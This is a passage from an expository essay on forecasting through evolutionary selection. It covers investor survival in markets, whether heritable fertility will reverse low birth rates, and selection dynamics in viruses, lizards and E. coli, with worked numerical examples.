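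Evidence for the theory comes from experiments in which people guess the results of a biased random process. They would earn the most by always guessing the likelier result, but many match their guesses to how often each result occurs. Brennan and Lo cite similar findings in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates, and argue that matching evolved long ago in response to shared risks. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, describe the evidence differently, saying that many species stick with the better option while humans tend to match. Feher da Silva and Baldo looked for a cause in cognitive limits by simulating animals that evolved to predict repeating sequences. If they are right, matching could be a side effect of how people make predictions, and shared risks would not be needed to explain it.

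The experiments also test the model only indirectly. Brennan and Lo acknowledge that it makes no predictions about choices that do not affect reproduction, such as bets for small prizes. The results support the model only if they reflect an inherited habit that people carry over from more important decisions. The mathematics of log growth does not depend on this interpretation, but the claim that it explains present-day human behavior does.

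### Market selection

An investor resembles a lineage in some ways. Wealth corresponds to the number of individuals, investment returns correspond to offspring, and an investment rule corresponds to an inherited trait. Selection among investors requires them to keep their rules, or pass them on with their wealth, long enough for differences in growth to add up.

The market selection hypothesis is the counterpart for financial markets of Alchian's argument about the survival of firms. It holds that traders with wrong beliefs lose money to traders with better ones until they are too poor to affect prices. Economists often credit the hypothesis to Milton Friedman (1953). Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, consider this incorrect and credit Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner with working out what the argument implies for asset markets. Blume and Easley tested the hypothesis mathematically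 in 1992, as did Alvaro Sandroni in 2000.

*The Market Organism* illustrates the process with two possible events, A and B, and two assets. One asset pays out if A happens and the other if B happens. In each period, investors consume the same fraction of their wealth and divide the rest between the assets according to their beliefs, as the Kelly rule requires. The price of each asset is then the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

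Suppose A happens 70 percent of the time and B happens otherwise. Two investors start with half of the wealth each. One correctly believes that the probability of A is 70 percent, and the other believes it is 90 percent. The price of the asset that pays on A is 0.80. If A happens, the accurate investor's share of the wealth falls to about 44 percent. If B happens, it rises to 75 percent. The logarithm of the ratio of the accurate investor's wealth to the other's rises by an average of 0.154 per period, so the accurate investor eventually owns almost everything. This growth rate is the same relative entropy as in the two-action model.

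Blume and Easley point out that the wealth shares change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Each investor corresponds to a hypothesis, and those who predicted events well gain a larger share of wealth. But a market of this kind cannot do better than its best investor. If the two investors put the probability at 60 and 90 percent, the price would approach 0.60, which is closer to the truth in relative entropy than 0.90 but still wrong.

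### Patience can compensate for wrong beliefs

Investors also differ in how much they save. A discount factor is the weight an investor gives to consumption one period from now relative to consumption today, so a patient investor's is close to 1. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of beliefs.

An investor whose index is lower than someone else's vanishes, meaning the investor's consumption approaches zero. This holds if the market is complete, so that people can trade on every possible event, and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

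People buy consumption in a possible future until its price equals the satisfaction from one more unit, multiplied by their discount factor for each period of delay and by the probability they give to that future. Everyone faces the same prices, so an investor who gives less weight than a rival to the future that actually arrives must get more satisfaction from one more unit than the rival does, and this gap keeps widening. The rival's satisfaction from one more unit cannot fall to zero, because total resources are limited. The investor's must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if the investor's consumption approaches zero.

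The table compares a patient investor who has wrong beliefs with an accurate investor who is less patient.

| Investor | Discount factor | Logarithm | Belief error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient but wrong | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0.010 | −0.030 |
| Accurate but less patient | 0.96 | −0.041 | 0 | −0.041 |

The patient investor ends up with almost all the wealth, despite having less accurate beliefs than the other investor. The patient investor's error of 0.01 is roughly that of someone who thinks a fair coin lands heads 57 percent of the time. The advantage in patience would make up for a belief of 60 percent, but not 61. As the patient investor's share of wealth grows, the price of a bet on heads approaches 0.57 and stays above the correct price of 0.50.

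This extends the argument for patience from Malthusian families to investors, whose fitness does not depend on having children. It also weakens the claim that markets select for true beliefs, because markets do so reliably only among equally patient investors. Under these conditions, attitudes to risk have no effect on survival, provided investors become desperate for more as their consumption approaches zero.

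In this example, the patient investor would need about 430 years on average to reach 99 percent of total consumption, if each period is a year and both investors have logarithmic preferences and start with equal consumption. Luck could make this much shorter or longer. No individual invests for that long, so the result applies to families, endowments or other institutions that keep the same beliefs and patience for centuries.

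### Incomplete markets, ties and growing economies

Real markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot trade on every possible event. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) show that the market selection hypothesis fails in incomplete markets, and that attitudes to risk can then affect who survives. In an example they find especially compelling, an overly optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate the market, because selection favors high saving even when it results from mistaken beliefs.

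Even in complete markets, wealth and prices may never settle. Suppose one investor believes a fair coin lands heads 40 percent of the time, and another, equally patient, believes it lands heads 60 percent of the time. Their errors are the same size, so neither has an advantage. Each repeatedly comes close to owning everything and then loses it, and the price of a bet that pays 1 on heads keeps moving between 0.40 and 0.60. With more than three possible events, some investors' share of wealth can shrink toward zero even though nobody has a higher survival index. This happens to investors whose beliefs lie between those of others, because someone with more extreme beliefs benefits more from any run of luck.

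The survival index also assumes that the economy does not grow too quickly. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, finds that in a growing economy, the investor with the lower effective risk aversion survives, all else equal. The standard description of preferences uses a single number for both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time. People with a high number want to spend some of their greater future wealth now, so they save less.

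A simplified case without risk shows the effect. The economy grows by 2 percent a year, and two investors, with risk aversion of 1 and 3, both discount the future at 2 percent. Each investor's consumption grows at the interest rate minus the discount rate, all divided by that investor's risk aversion. If the less risk-averse investor owns nearly everything, the interest rate has to be 4 percent for that investor's consumption to keep pace with the economy. The other investor's consumption then grows by only 0.67 percent a year, so its share of total consumption shrinks towards zero.

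This seems to conflict with the two-action model, in which selection under shared risk produces caution. But Brennan and Lo's animals cannot save, so risk affects only their immediate reproduction, while Muraviev's investors also choose how much to leave for the future. In a growing economy, an advantage in saving can outweigh the disadvantage of taking more risk. A forecast of descendants' attitudes to risk would have to specify which of these situations they will face.

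Muraviev also finds that accuracy is not always an advantage when investors learn from a public signal. If some investors are overconfident about the signal and others underconfident, the survivor may be one who wrongly treats it as noise. An investor who greatly overestimates the signal's value can do worse.

### Learning without knowing the right model

Blume and Easley's results favor investors who correct their beliefs by Bayesian learning. These investors start with a set of possible models and use Bayes' rule to shift weight to those that predict well. If the true model is in the set, they learn it, and they learn it faster when the set is smaller, so investors with smaller sets survive against those with larger ones.

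*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesians with no-regret learners, a type of algorithm from computer science. Regret is the log growth an investor has missed so far by not following the best fixed investment rule, chosen in hindsight. A no-regret learner adjusts its investments so that its average regret per period approaches zero, whatever happens in the market. It does not need a list of models that includes the true one.

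Low average regret does not guarantee survival. At any time, the logarithm of the ratio between two investors' wealth equals its starting value plus the difference between their total regrets. An investor therefore survives only if its total regret does not keep growing relative to any competitor's. A Bayesian who starts with a finite set of models that includes the true one has constant expected regret, while a good no-regret learner's total regret grows with the logarithm of time. If that total is ln T after T periods, the learner's regret averages only about 0.007 per period over the first 1,000 periods, but its wealth relative to a rival with constant regret falls to roughly a thousandth of its starting value.

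The Bayesian's advantage is fragile. If the true model is missing from the set, the Bayesian settles on the closest one and loses a constant amount of log growth per period, so any no-regret learner eventually wins. If that loss is 0.001 per period and the rival's regret after T periods is ln T, the Bayesian stays ahead for about 9,100 periods, then falls behind permanently. Easley and colleagues show that a Bayesian also vanishes if it makes small random mistakes in weighing new evidence against old, even if these mistakes average zero. A single change in the environment can be just as harmful, because the Bayesian may already have almost ruled out the model that becomes correct.

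Easley and colleagues propose two compromises. One is a Bayesian investor that never lets the weight of any model become too small, so that it can recover if that model becomes correct later. The other is an investor that follows a Bayesian strategy while simulating a no-regret learner, and switches to the learner's strategy if the Bayesian one falls too far behind. Selection therefore favors different kinds of investor depending on how stable the environment is and whether anyone has the right model. Over very long periods, a fixed set of models seems unlikely to remain adequate, which favors the more flexible methods.

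### Can careless traders persist?

In the models so far, an investor's advantage does not depend on how common its strategy is. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) drops this assumption. Careless traders, who rely on emotion, trends or rules of thumb, create mispricing. Disciplined traders profit from it, so they do best when they are rare. They also benefit careless traders by making it easier to trade and keeping prices close to their proper values.

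In one of Zhang's examples, disciplined traders have a fitness of 1 + (1 − x) − 0.4, where x is their share of all traders and 0.4 is the extra cost of disciplined trading. Careless traders have a fitness of 1 + 0.6x. The two are equal at x = 0.375. The disciplined group grows faster below that share, and the careless group grows faster above it. The market therefore returns to an evolutionary equilibrium of 37.5 percent disciplined and 62.5 percent careless traders after any disturbance that leaves some of each, so bounded rationality persists.

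Zhang expects algorithmic and AI-based trading to lower the cost of discipline. If its extra cost fell from 0.4 to zero, the disciplined share would rise to 62.5 percent. Careless trading would disappear only if it cost at least 0.6 more than disciplined trading. But if each type makes conditions worse for the other, as might happen when many traders use similar data and models, the mix becomes a tipping point. Whichever type starts above its share in that mix then takes over.

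Zhang assumes these benefits and harms instead of deriving them from how prices form, and does not test the model with data. In Blume and Easley's complete markets, careless traders with correctable errors get no such benefit, and they vanish if their rivals are equally patient and more accurate. Whether careless traders persist in real markets depends on whether they gain more from better prices and easier trading than they lose through their mistakes. Measuring this would require long-run data on the wealth of different kinds of traders.

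## Families with inherited fertility: will low birth rates reverse?

Researchers have better long-run records on families than on traders, because surveys and genealogies show how many children people had and how many siblings they grew up with. Human birth rates are therefore the closest available test of a long-run selection forecast. The forecast is that low birth rates will not last, because people who tend to have large families leave more descendants.

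Demographers usually measure birth rates with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she experienced the current birth rate at each age. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. Two-thirds of the world's people live in countries below that level, according to *Experts* (Nater, 2026), an article from the campaign group Population Connection.

### Low fertility as a temporary disequilibrium

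Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, which fits Bostrom's view that humans are far from evolutionary equilibrium. If technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a desire for descendants for their own sake, or a strong aversion to birth control. Ideas that favor large families might become dominant in the culture sooner than that.

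Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and sees large families as a divine blessing. He cites a 1953 study and gives an average of nine children per woman. If that rate continued and every child survived and stayed in the sect, the sect would multiply by 4.5 each generation. A group of 50,000 would then pass eight billion in eight generations.

Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom warns that if large families returned, population growth could overtake economic growth and restore the Malthusian condition. He adds that this could happen much faster among minds that can copy themselves.

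Hanson made a similar argument in a 2009 essay, *This is the Dreamtime*, which also mentions the Hutterites. In Hanson's view, our distant ancestors lived close to subsistence and behaved in ways that helped them reproduce, and our distant descendants will do the same. People today live in a brief, rich period in between, when wealth protects them from the consequences of false beliefs and of values that leave them fewer descendants. In a later post, *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson admits having thought too little about how painful the return to adaptive behavior might be.

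Assadi puts the economic part of the argument more cautiously. If people can extract only limited wealth from fixed resources, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth might then reduce it to subsistence. A shrinking population would first have to start growing again, and whether it does depends partly on how strongly children resemble their parents in fertility.

### One generation of selection

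Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The response is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. Heritability is the fraction of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences. The selection differential is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in their whole generation, including people without children.

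Suppose that of 100 women, 20 have no children, 20 have one, 35 have two, 15 have three and 10 have four. They have 175 children, an average of 1.75 each. But the average child grows up in a family with 2.6 children, because larger families contribute more children. The difference between these two averages, 0.85, is the selection differential. It equals the variance of family size divided by its mean, which is the selection term of the Price equation when the trait is fertility itself.

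*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that heritability estimates for modern populations tend to fall between 0.2 and 0.4. At the midpoint of 0.3, the next generation would average 1.75 + 0.3 × 0.85, or about 2.0 children. Another generation of similar selection would bring the average above replacement.

Selection normally removes genetic variation in fertility, because genes that raise fertility spread until everyone has them. Among Danish twins, the heritability of fertility was indeed close to zero before birth rates fell, but it reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the decline. Collins and Page suggest that changes such as better contraception gave existing genetic differences new effects. A weak desire for children, for example, makes little difference to family size if people cannot prevent pregnancies.

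### A world projection with heritable fertility

The United Nations assumes that after a country's fertility falls below replacement, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation and kept the UN's method for countries where fertility was still falling. They set heritability at 0.3 and generation length at 30 years. They assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events.

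| Median projection | UN method | Heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility rate, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe's fertility rate | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America's fertility rate | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| Europe's population in 2100 | 660 million | 800 million |

In their model, the chance that world population stops growing this century is less than 5 percent, compared with 30 percent in an earlier UN-style projection.

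The Poisson assumption has a large effect on the results. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the selection differential is always one child. The model therefore adds 0.3 children per woman every generation, or 0.05 every five years. Over the 85 years from the early 2010s to the late 2090s, this adds up to 0.85, close to the gap of 0.82 between the two projections for North America.

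Nothing in the equation stops this increase. After ten generations, women would average three more children than they did at the start. Collins and Page see no particular reason to expect world population to stabilize by itself after 2100, although they say political or cultural forces might limit it. They acknowledge that their projection assumes no new shock or lifestyle will reduce fertility.

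### How closely do children resemble their parents?

The speed of any recovery depends heavily on how heritable fertility is, and estimates differ. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites a study of birth intervals that put the genetic share of the variation in fertility at about 0.15. *Polygenic scores for dizygotic twinning* lists an estimate of 0.02 from a 2023 study of about 786,000 people. That estimate covers only the genetic variants the study measured, so the full heritability is probably higher.

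The table shows how long a fertility rate of 1.5 would take to reach 2.1 if the selection differential stayed at one child and nothing else changed.

| Heritability | Extra children per generation | Years to reach replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 900 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 120 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 60 |

Many of the higher estimates come from studies of twins, which can overstate heritability if twins influence each other. For example, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, found that the estimated heritability of the part of pay that depends on the employer fell substantially when they excluded twins who worked at the same firm. Twins who affect each other's decisions about having children could inflate heritability estimates for fertility in the same way.

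A forecaster can avoid separating genes from upbringing by measuring how many more children people have for each extra sibling they grew up with. This number replaces heritability in the breeder's equation. *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* (Vogl 2020) estimated it from surveys of nearly a million women in 40 developing countries. Where the fertility rate was below 3 children per woman, differences in family size among mothers raised their daughters' average fertility by about 4 percent.

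At a fertility rate of 2.5, a 4 percent increase is 0.1 children, a third of what Collins and Page's model adds per generation. If the gains accumulated at 4 percent a generation, a population would need about 260 years to go from 1.5 to 2.1. Rich countries may differ from the ones Vogl studied, but the result suggests that a heritability of 0.3 could be too high for projecting fertility.

Vogl also found that the resemblance between mothers and daughters can disappear or reverse. Before birth rates fall, richer and more educated parents have more children. Their children also get more schooling, and educated people are the first to have small families when birth rates start to fall. So in many of the older groups of women surveyed, those with more siblings had fewer children. A forecast that large families would keep producing large families would have been wrong about those lineages within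 one generation.

Evidence from richer countries is also mixed. *The impact of parental investment on lifetime reproductive success in Iceland* used a genealogy covering more than two centuries. The number of children people had correlated at 0.19 between siblings but at 0.00 between parents and children. The conditions people grew up in may have mattered more than anything they inherited.

*Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that people in France from larger families tended to have more children themselves, but that this link weakened among those born since the mid-1950s. After adjusting for social background, the link was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of developed countries had found a stable or strengthening link.

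### Children who leave high-fertility groups

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models the fall in birth rates as the spread of new lifestyles. In the model, people inherit a preference for large or small families from their parents but can also copy lifestyles from others. At first, most people would prefer small families but have large ones, because they have no other example to follow. When someone introduces a small-family lifestyle, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. People who still prefer large families then leave more descendants, and fertility recovers.

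Summarizing this work in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran (2016) explains that a recovery in fertility is inevitable if children inherit their parents' preferences very reliably. Low fertility lasts only if new lifestyles that favor small families keep appearing at a high rate.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that low fertility can also last without new lifestyles. In their model, women in a high-fertility group have F daughters on average, and each daughter stays in the group with probability p. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

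p × F < 1.

Everyone else has fewer than one daughter on average, so the whole population eventually shrinks too.

In one of their examples, people can join the high-fertility group as well as leave it. High-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters, of whom 80 percent stay in the group. Other women have 0.33 daughters, of whom 25 percent join it. The high-fertility group levels off at about 76 percent of the population, and the population shrinks by about 1.3 percent each generation. It shrinks because too many daughters leave the high-fertility group, even though mothers and daughters resemble each other in fertility and the group has enough children to replace itself. If slightly more than 81 percent stayed, the population would grow.

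The larger a group's families, the greater the share of children who can leave before the group starts to shrink. Ignoring deaths and new members, a group that averages 2.4 children per woman can lose one child in six, one that averages three can lose one in three, and one that averages nine can lose more than three-quarters. A sect like the Hutterites, Bostrom's example, could therefore grow even if many children left, as long as those who stayed kept having very large families.

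Arenberg and colleagues report that the share of Americans who describe themselves as religious fell from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. Religious Americans had more children than others throughout this period, so the number of people leaving religion probably outweighed the extra births. Closed communities like the Hutterites may keep far more of their children, so forecasts of their growth require separate figures for how many leave.

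Political groups show a similar difference. City Journal's *Shall the Right-Wingers Inherit the Earth?* (2026) describes an analysis of Americans born between the mid-twentieth century and 1982, in which conservatives averaged more than 2.1 children and liberals about 1.8. Having children may make some parents more conservative, but the analysis cites evidence that political views also predict later family size. If the two groups started at equal size and averaged 2.1 and 1.8 children, they would stay equal if a net 7 percent or so of conservatives' children became liberals.

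High-fertility groups may also stop having large families. Among both religious and nonreligious American women, those born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children than those born in the 1940s. Arenberg and colleagues also examined 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60 percent of the world's births. In all but two, younger generations of women had fewer children by age 30 than older generations. In India, the same was true in all 16 groups they defined by region, religion, education, and urban or rural residence. If even the most fertile groups fall below replacement, the population will shrink no matter how many of their children stay in the group.

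### Selection and faster changes in birth rates

An earlier forecast of this kind has not come true so far. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a broad increase to above replacement. Instead, birth rates in high-income countries have fallen to record lows, according to *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (Kearney and Levine, 2026). In the United States, annual births per 1,000 women of childbearing age stayed between about 65 and 71 for decades. They started falling around 2007 and reached 54.6 in 2023, according to *Demographic Headwinds* (Kearney and Pardue, 2026).

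Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, study completed fertility, the average number of children that women of a given generation have over their lifetimes. This measure does not fall just because women have children later. Their main result, as quoted in the blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), is that completed fertility has at some point fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries, and no later generation in any of them has reached 2.1.

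The lack of a return to replacement fertility so far is weaker evidence against selection than it may seem. Even with a heritability of 0.3, a country at 1.5 children per woman would need two generations to get there, and many countries have not had that long. The continued decline in fertility is stronger evidence. Arenberg and colleagues object that Collins and Page's model implies rising fertility in every country that has completed the transition to small families, whereas fertility in developed countries has fallen over the past half century. Some other influence must have outweighed any effect of selection.

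*Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, also by Kearney and Levine, attributes the decline to "shifting priorities", a broad change in what adults want from life that makes parenthood less important. It concludes that short-term changes in incomes and prices cannot explain the decline.

Such changes can be much faster than selection. In Collins and Page's model, selection adds 0.1 children per woman each decade. World fertility fell from a little under five children per woman in 1950 to a little over two in 2025, a loss of almost 0.4 per decade. In China, it fell from 6 to about 2.75 during the 1970s. A government campaign for later marriage and fewer births accounted for about 30 percent of China's decline before 1980. The selection term in the Price equation may have been positive throughout, but the change between parents and children was negative and larger.

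In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson doubts that selection will reverse the decline soon. Selection had no visible effect during the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome or during the last few centuries of falling fertility, and Hanson is suspicious of the idea that it would become strong enough now. The Danish evidence partly answers this objection, because the heritability of fertility there was close to zero until fertility began to fall. Selection could also have slowed the recent decline without reversing it.

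A coauthor's comment defending the heritability paper argues that anyone offering a cultural explanation must show how culture can keep offsetting an effect that accumulates every generation. Collins and Page also argue that people may be adapting to modern life. Birth control is already highly effective, and women in rich countries already work almost as much as men, so these changes can't go much further. To reduce fertility again, a new influence would have to affect people whose families stayed large despite the earlier ones. Collins and Page mention highly attractive virtual reality as one possibility.

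Selection could still raise birth rates through a small group that keeps having many children and retains them as members. Suppose a group makes up 0.1 percent of a population, and its women average 1.5 daughters who stay, while other women average 0.75 daughters. If we ignore how those who leave add to the rest of the population, the group's size relative to the rest doubles every generation, and it becomes a majority in about ten generations, or 300 years. Hanson mentions the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, as possible successors, but doubts that their takeover would end cultural drift, the change in norms that selection does not guide. The forecast requires the group's fertility and retention to stay high for three centuries, even as it grows from a small minority within a richer society into a majority.

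## Bacteria and cyclic contests: when selection settles and when it does not

Bacteria in a laboratory can pass through ten generations in a day and a half, which would take humans about 300 years. Experiments with microbes can therefore run for enough generations to show whether selection brings a population to an equilibrium or keeps changing it.

### A process that settles

If each type has a fixed fitness and mutation turns types into one another at fixed rates, selection and mutation eventually balance, and the population settles into a stable mix of types. Harris models this by multiplying the numbers of all the types by the same matrix every generation. The population settles without oscillating if mutation between any two types is equally likely in both directions. This result does not apply to Harris's branching model of AI systems that design their successors, in which no program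 ever recurs.

The stable mix doesn't always centre on the fittest type. In the earlier "survival of the flattest" example, a low, broad fitness peak beat a tall, narrow one, but that result depends on the size of the mutations. The table applies Harris's formula to the same two peaks, with heights of 1 and 2.

| Typical mutation relative to the tall peak's width | Growth factor on the tall peak | Growth factor on the broad peak |
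|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 1.22 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The advantage switches when the size of a typical mutation is about 0.79 times the width of the tall peak. More frequent mutations can have the same effect as larger ones. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* uses the term "critical mutation rate" for the rate above which a population can no longer stay on the fitter peak but can still stay on the flatter one.

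An early test used viroids, plant pathogens made of a short piece of RNA. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes a contest between a fast-growing viroid that mutations easily damaged and a slower one that tolerated them better. The fast viroid did better in ordinary plants, but the slower one did better when the researchers exposed the plants to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations.

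Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, ran a more detailed test with two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. They first let both adapt to the same cells for about 100 generations. Average fitness did not change over another 50 generations, so both populations were probably close to a balance between mutation and selection. The first population contained the fastest-growing viruses but also many very unfit ones, while fitness varied less in the second.

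The first population won when the two competed under normal conditions. Sanjuán and colleagues then added a chemical that causes mutations, and the second population won at doses above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A different chemical gave a similar result.

The researchers measured robustness directly by growing 24 lineages from each population for about 25 generations, keeping the lineages so small that selection could remove few harmful mutations. They estimated that an average harmful mutation reduced the first virus's fitness by 44 percent and the second's by only 6 percent. After treatment, the second virus carried more mutations than the first, which counts against the alternative explanation that it won by keeping the chemical out of its RNA. The experiment is good evidence that the effect exists, although only at mutation rates well above normal for these viruses. Forecasters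 could mostly ignore the effect for descendants who copy themselves accurately.

### Changing environments and adapting rivals

Many populations never get as close to equilibrium as these viruses did. Desmond (2017), in *Selection in a Complex World*, thinks this may be true of most cases of natural selection. A population may stay far from equilibrium because its environment changes, rivals adapt to one another, competing types beat each other in a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), or it never runs out of improvements.

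A change in the environment can make selection much faster. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* reports that the fitness of bacteria rose by 56 percent in 1,000 generations when nitrogen limited their growth. Similar gains had taken at least 20,000 generations in Lenski's long-term experiment, where carbon limits growth. Bacteria that spent 1,000 generations in that carbon-limited environment showed no significant gain. A population may keep improving without getting closer to an equilibrium if conditions keep changing before it has adapted to them. Assadi's argument about institutions and rapid technological change applies the same idea to human history.

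Rivals can have this effect on each other even if nothing else changes. Suppose two equally common strains each improve their growth rate by 1 percent every 100 generations. After 1,000 generations, both grow about 10 percent faster than their ancestors, but each still makes up half of the population. A forecast based on shares would miss the steady progress that a forecast based on growth rates would show.

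The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973) that species generally face this situation. In the fossil record, older groups seemed about as likely to die out as newer ones. Van Valen explained this by arguing that each species' improvements make conditions worse for others, so all have to keep adapting to survive. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

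Decaestecker and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, tested the idea by reviving water fleas and their bacterial parasites from different layers of mud. Parasites were better at infecting water fleas from their own layer than water fleas from earlier or later ones, so adapting to their current hosts gave them no lasting advantage.

So each generation can outcompete the one before it without improving by any fixed standard. In a cyclic contest, a type can even lose to one that its predecessors replaced long ago.

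### The mathematics of rock, paper, scissors

Zhang's model of careless and disciplined traders has a stable mix because each type does better when it is rare. When three types beat one another in a circle, a rare type does not always have an advantage, because its success also depends on which of the other two is common.

Let r, p and s be the population shares of rock, paper and scissors. Individuals meet at random, the winner of each encounter gains b, the loser loses a, and ties have no effect. Fitness in this model is a growth rate, so it can be negative:

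- rock: bs − ap
- paper: br − as
- scissors: bp − ar

In the replicator equation, each type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average fitness. For example, if a and b are both 1 and the shares are 50 percent rock, 30 percent paper and 20 percent scissors, average fitness is zero. Paper then grows at a rate of 0.3, while rock shrinks at 0.1 and scissors at 0.2. As paper becomes common, scissors starts to grow, and later rock does.

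All three types have the same fitness when each makes up a third of the population. To find out whether the population approaches this mix, let V = r × p × s. V is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and it is zero if any type is missing. The replicator equation gives

d(ln V)/dt = (b − a)/2 × [(r − p)² + (p − s)² + (s − r)²].

The expression in square brackets is positive unless all the shares are equal, so the sign of b − a determines the result. If winners gain more than losers lose, V rises and the population spirals inward to equal shares, which are an evolutionary equilibrium. If gains and losses are equal, V stays constant and the population repeats the same cycle forever. If losers lose more than winners gain, V falls and the population spirals outward, and each type in turn makes up nearly the whole population.

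The outward spiral slows as it grows. If a is twice b, each type stays dominant for about twice as long as the one before it. If the rarest type falls to 1 percent during one turn, the rarest type falls to roughly 0.01 percent in the next and about one in 100 million in the turn after that. No share ever reaches zero in the equation, but a real population would soon lose a type, and the winner between the remaining two would take over.

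Gains and losses can also differ between the three types. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) gives a theorem from Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund for this case. The population approaches the mixed state if the product of the three gains is larger than the product of the three losses, and the edge if it is smaller. With gains of 3, 1 and 1 and losses of 1, 1 and 2, the products are 3 and 2, so the mixed state is stable even though one type loses more from a defeat than it gains from a win.

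The same cycle repeats endlessly only with an exact balance, which real populations are unlikely to have. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that in a finite population, chance pushes the cycle outward even if gains and losses are equal. Other influences on fitness can push it either way, according to *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (2026). If crowding lowers each type's fitness in proportion to its share, the paper's formula implies that an otherwise neutral cycle spirals inward. If common types instead benefit because they find mates more easily, it can spiral outward. With some combinations of these two effects, the population approaches equal shares from some starting points and the edge from others, so a forecaster would have to know where it started.

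### Lizards and toxic bacteria

*The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (Sinervo and Lively, 1996) reports such a contest among side-blotched lizards in California. Males with orange throats defend large territories and take females from blue-throated males. Males with yellow throats look like females and sneak into orange males' territories to mate. Blue males guard their mates closely, which hinders yellow males.

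Sinervo and Lively followed the lizards from 1990 to 1995 and estimated each male's mating success from how much his home range overlapped with those of females. Each type could increase when the type it beats was common. The most common type changed from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue. This is good evidence for a cyclic contest, but a single cycle is too short to show whether the swings in the types' frequencies were shrinking, growing or staying the same size.

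In *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors* (2002), Kerr, Riley and colleagues set up a cyclic contest between three strains of *E. coli*. One strain produced a toxin, one was sensitive to it, and one was resistant. The toxic strain killed the sensitive one. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrew the toxic one, because making the toxin slows growth even more.

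Kerr and colleagues grew the strains in three ways and transferred them to fresh medium every day. In shaken flasks, the toxic strain wiped out the sensitive one, and the resistant strain then displaced the toxic one. The same thing happened on plates when the researchers scrambled the positions of the bacteria at each transfer. On plates where they preserved the positions, all three strains survived throughout the experiment. Bacteria there competed only with their neighbours, so patches of each strain gained ground from one rival while losing it to the other, and none could take over the whole plate.

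The strains and their advantages were the same in all three treatments, so forecasters need to know both which type beats which and whether competitors meet throughout the population or only locally. Hanson's competing cultures, for example, might last longer if each mainly competes with its neighbours.

### The long-term *E. coli* experiment

Richard Lenski's long-term experiment tests whether a population in a constant environment eventually stops improving. In 1988, he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Each day, researchers move 1 percent of each culture into fresh medium with a small amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the next transfer.

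The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can later revive them to compete against their descendants. They measure fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates. The populations had reached 82,000 generations by September 2025, according to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *Return of the coli*.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, found that fitness over the first 50,000 generations seemed to increase without bound. They compared two curves that both slow down over time. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted formulas, where t is the number of generations:

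- hyperbolic curve: fitness = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)
- power law: fitness = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

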